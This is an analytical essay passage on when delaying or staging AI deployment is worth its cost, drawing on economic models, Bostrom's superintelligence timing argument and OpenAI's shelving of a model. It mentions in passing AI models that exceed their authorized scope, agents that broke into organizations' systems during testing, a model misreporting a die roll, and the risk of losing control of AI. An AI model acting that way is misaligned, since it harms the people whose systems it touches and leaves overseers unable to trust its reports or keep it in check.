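Fast updates can also do damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew it within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time because they could no longer start. A mistaken ethical correction, such as a new rule that makes a chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone, could reach every user just as quickly and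 would be harder to notice, because nothing would crash.

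## When delay is worth its cost

If a hospital can take out a faulty system within weeks, installing it too early is a small mistake. If the hospital has let go of the staff who used to do the work, the same mistake can last for years. A regulator choosing between release now and more testing can weigh both situations with one rule. Wait if

> chance of a serious fault × chance that waiting reveals it × harm the fault would do > benefit lost during the wait

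Delay is worthwhile when the expected harm it avoids exceeds its opportunity cost. If nobody learns anything during the delay, it avoids no expected harm.

### The same fault, with and without a way back

Suppose the sepsis system would catch 20 more cases a month than staff do, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault. With the fault, it would miss 30 more cases a month than staff, perhaps because it misreads the records of elderly patients. Six months of tests on old records would show for certain whether it has the fault.

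When hospitals can go back to their old way of working, they can switch off a faulty system. They notice the fault after two months, having missed 60 extra cases. There is a 5% chance of this, so testing first prevents 3 missed cases on average. But if the system is sound, hospitals give up 120 diagnoses during six months of testing. The chance of that is 95%, so the average loss is 114 diagnoses.

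Now suppose the hospitals can't go back, and need ten years to replace the system. The fault would then cost 3,600 diagnoses.

| | Harm if the system is faulty | Expected harm avoided by testing | Expected benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals can remove it | 60 | 3 | 114 | Install now |
| Hospitals are stuck with it | 3,600 | 180 | 114 | Test first |

Hospitals that can remove the system after installing it should install it at once unless the chance of a fault is above two in three, while those that can't remove it should test it first if that chance is above about 3%.

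A death from a missed infection matters as much as a death during testing, whether or not hospitals can remove the system. But the harm from waiting stops growing once hospitals install the system, while the harm from a faulty system they can't remove keeps growing even after everyone knows about the fault.

Even permanent harm doesn't justify waiting until everyone is certain. Suppose each month of testing has a one-in-four chance of revealing the fault, if there is one. The first month prevents 45 missed cases on average but loses 19 diagnoses because the system isn't in use. The second month prevents 34 missed cases and the third 25, but the fourth prevents only 19, the same number it loses. The hospitals should test for three months and then install the system, accepting a 2% chance that the fault is still there. A rule that AI must behave better than people before anyone uses it has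 no such stopping point unless someone adds one.

### Does time reveal the harm, or does use?

The tests in this example used old records, so the hospitals could learn about the fault without exposing any patients to it. Two well-known economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions about whether this kind of learning is possible and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries won't be able to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. Under the rule for permanent harm, applied again each year, an industry should switch once the year's gain exceeds the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied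 by the chance of getting stuck and the loss from being stuck.

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves more quickly, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

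These waits are long partly because the new technology offers little at first. In the example, it starts out no better than the old one, and in the 40-year version it pulls ahead by only 0.6% a year. With these numbers, even the safest industries would wait about 18 years under the formula. If the technology started out 30% more productive, they would adopt it immediately. Waymo's cars, which already crash much less often than human drivers, are much closer to this second case.

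In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and are more likely to notice them the more widely they use it. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 100 a year, but has a 30% chance of also doing damage worth 400 a year, and that next year's benefits and harms count 90% as much as this year's. Using it everywhere for a year loses 20 on average, since 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20. But by the end of the year everyone knows whether it is harmful, and in the 70% of cases where it isn't, they keep using it the next year, which is worth 0.7 × 100 × 0.9 = 63. The expected total is a gain of 43, so the system is worth adopting even though people expect it to do net harm in its first year.

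That holds only if they can withdraw the system after deploying it. If they can't, they should not deploy it, because they expect to lose 20 in the first year and 18 in the second. If a year of laboratory tests could settle the question instead, they should wait for the results whether or not they could withdraw the system.

| | Harm shows only in use | A year of tests would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
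| People can withdraw the system | Adopt now (+43) | Wait (+63) |
| People can't withdraw it | Don't adopt (0) | Wait (+63) |

The system is the same in all four cells. Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman mainly in the choice of column, and Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose theirs mostly for simplicity. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risks.

The result in the bottom-left cell improves when the danger is slightly smaller. If the chance of harm is 26%, the best plan is to adopt the system in just under half of the places that could use it, then extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This plan is worth 12, while adopting the system everywhere immediately would lose about 8.

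The value of delay depends on whether a fault can be found safely before deployment. Auditing a lending system with invented applications, or testing whether a language model will misreport a die roll, puts nobody at risk. Gans's best examples of faults that laboratory tests won't reveal are harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation once a chatbot can write their essays. The problem with how Waymo's cars behave around school buses was also discovered on the road.

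People don't automatically learn from using a system, though. The software that ranked Black patients as healthier than they were had been in use for years before researchers obtained the records and examined them. Gans's model assumes that evidence appears automatically and that the planner always acts on it, but the officials who ran Robodebt had plenty of evidence of its problems and continued anyway.

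### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, makes the most extreme argument against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than any human. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure aging.

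His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It still raises average life expectancy as long as

> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

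which is true for any x below about 97%.

Never launching is a weak alternative because people could launch later, when it is safer, and Bostrom's next model includes this option. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while safety research reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone by a fixed proportion. If that risk is 50% today and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the best time to launch under his formula is almost nine years from now, when the risk is 32%. Waiting another year at that point would cut the risk by only 1.6 percentage points, and the deaths during that year would slightly outweigh that benefit.

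Bostrom adds many refinements, such as caution about gambling with one's life and a preference for sooner over later. These change the recommended date, but most of the delays stay modest unless the starting risk is very high. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he advises them to build it quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). His argument would justify taking enormous risks, yet it still supports a delay just before release, which is when an ethical bar would apply.

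He is wary of government-imposed pauses. One that comes too early may discredit later ones. Others might push the work toward less careful developers, exempt the military, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The results depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, so extinction matters only as a loss to the eight billion people alive now. If humanity could instead expect 100 billion more people, each counting as much as someone alive now, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save more than a billion lives on average. A year's delay would still lose about 62 million lives, but it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by as little as 0.06 percentage points.

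Suppose people alive today would make a much smaller concession and give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. In the example that began with a 50% risk, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that this restriction lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the mere output of a calculation. Bostrom stated the restriction openly, and his title mentions "existing people". But a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison will miss the restriction.

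Häggström also objects that the model adds up people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. He thinks the average person, offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the question mad. Many people want humanity to continue, and not only for the sake of their own grandchildren. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since the old care about the young and the young about the old, but this can't account for concern for people who aren't yet born.

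Lack of consent can also be a reason to delay. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree, but not everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. The governors who criticized Altman made a similar point about who gets to accept harm for others. People dying of cancer never agreed to a delay either, so a vote should include the sick. But I don't think the two objections are equally strong, because most people see a difference between failing to rescue someone and exposing them to a new danger.

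When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, one reader proposed a trade in which 97% of people are killed now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this trade is equivalent to Bostrom's because average life expectancy is the same. Most people would find it monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, while Bostrom's gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead. Both answers seem right, but they also mean that the figure can't justify a launch.

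Other readers asked why the only alternative to superintelligence was dying at the usual age, when ordinary medicine might also extend lives. Bostrom models a sharp fall in death rates before superintelligence is launched and finds that it makes the best pause longer, though not dramatically. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

### What users lost when OpenAI shelved a model

The enormous benefits Bostrom describes would come from a technology that nobody has built, so a company can't attribute them to its latest chatbot. When a company withholds a particular product, users lose its advantage over the next best one available.

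In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because internal tests showed it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Soon after, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol.

The public never used the shelved model, so any estimate of the loss has to start from a guess about how much better it was than the model people already had. Suppose the available model, Sol, saves a typical user five hours a week, and the shelved model, Astra, would have saved five and a half. Over three months, each user loses about six and a half hours. Comparing Astra with having no AI at all would put the loss at more than 70 hours, which is eleven times too high.

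Even six and a half hours may be too high an estimate. If an agent that oversteps its permissions causes one mess a year that takes 26 hours to clean up, the advantage disappears. On the other hand, an average hides users with a problem that only the strongest model can solve. A scientist with such a problem loses the result, or at least has to wait for it.

Shelving a model makes people safer only if what they use instead is safer. If Sol, or a rival's model, overstepped as often as Astra, the decision would have made little difference to OpenAI's users.

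The same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a much greater sacrifice, a slowdown across the whole industry. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), he argued that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. Häggström had attacked an earlier essay of Amodei's for insisting on pressing ahead.

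When one company withholds a model, its customers can use a rival's, so they lose only the difference between the two. If every company slows down, the rival's model is late too, and users lose a year's progress. The safety gain is also larger, because no other company is releasing the dangerous version. Users therefore lose more under Amodei's proposal than under OpenAI's decision, but the proposal also addresses dangers that one company can't remove alone.

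Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated what a slowdown might cost. He models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. In one policy, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops at its original pace. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late can keep that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research.

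In Gan's scenario, this policy reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Customers give up 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all services in the first two years. Another version, which starts with seven and a half months of safety research, reduces their loss to about 4% if the research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

The case for that trade depends on the 75%, an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, either. If it provides less than 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under his limit without delaying development by more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. Bostrom wants the pause at the end, when researchers have the finished system. Gan agrees that later research may be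 more productive, but points out that a late pause can't reduce the risks people have already faced.

### Releasing in stages

A regulator can release a system in stages instead of choosing between releasing it everywhere and keeping it off the market. Each stage is reversible, and the next begins only if the last one went well. RAND's three release rules for self-driving cars each set a single safety threshold for sale, whereas a staged rule would set several.

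Suppose a tenth of the region's hospitals install the sepsis system for two months, half of them use it for the next two, and then all of them do. If the system is sound, the region loses 56 diagnoses through this staged rollout, compared with 80 if every hospital waited four months. If it is faulty, and the hospitals notice during the first stage, the region misses 6 extra cases instead of the 60 it would miss if every hospital had installed the system at once. The hospitals also learn how nurses respond to the warnings, which they can't learn from old records.

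Several economic models support something like this. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk industries adopt a technology freely and barring riskier ones until a set date. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends taxing risky research and setting a fixed limit on experiments, and compares this approach to regulatory sandboxes, in which governments let companies try out new products.

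In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a company may expand a technology in each period, and raise or lower the cap as evidence comes in. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. The cap stops it from expanding too fast, and if it chooses to expand more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, assuming that the regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and enforce the limit.

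Each stage needs a limited scope, such as certain wards or certain kinds of request, and monitoring by someone who would notice a fault, including one that affects only a small group. The operator needs a tested way to go back to working without the system. It could test this by switching the system off for a day and seeing whether the ward copes. Staff also need to keep the skills to take over. In a commentary for general readers, Gans (2024) calls for making AI adoption more reversible as a kind of insurance.

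These safeguards have drawbacks. If nurses handle one patient in ten without the system to stay in practice, the region makes 2 fewer diagnoses a month. Even that much practice may not preserve their skills, because the Polish doctors whose unaided detection rate fell were still doing some examinations without AI. Monitoring is expensive, as the Therabot trial showed. The hospitals in the last stage also wait months for the system while patients elsewhere benefit.

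Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular injury, a hospital can be 95% confident only that it happens to fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A tenth of the region treats 100 sepsis patients a month, so ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would take 25 years. Other harms take time to appear no matter how many people use the system, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note, so a two-month stage will miss them.

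Some harms occur only at full scale. In the hiring example, a trial at the first firm would have succeeded, because the harm came only when the second firm bought the same algorithm. A regulator could catch this only by measuring how applicants fare across all the firms.

Staged deployment also depends on people being able and willing to go back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw it. A government that has already spent the expected savings has a strong reason to read ambiguous trial results as good. Writing down the conditions for expanding or stopping before the trial starts helps, as does letting someone who doesn't stand to gain from the system judge whether it met them.

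For the most capable models, the first stage may come too late. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The agents that broke into real organizations' systems in 2026 did so during testing, before any public release. To limit that kind of danger, developers have to start in the laboratory, restricting what a model can access while people are still finding out what it does.
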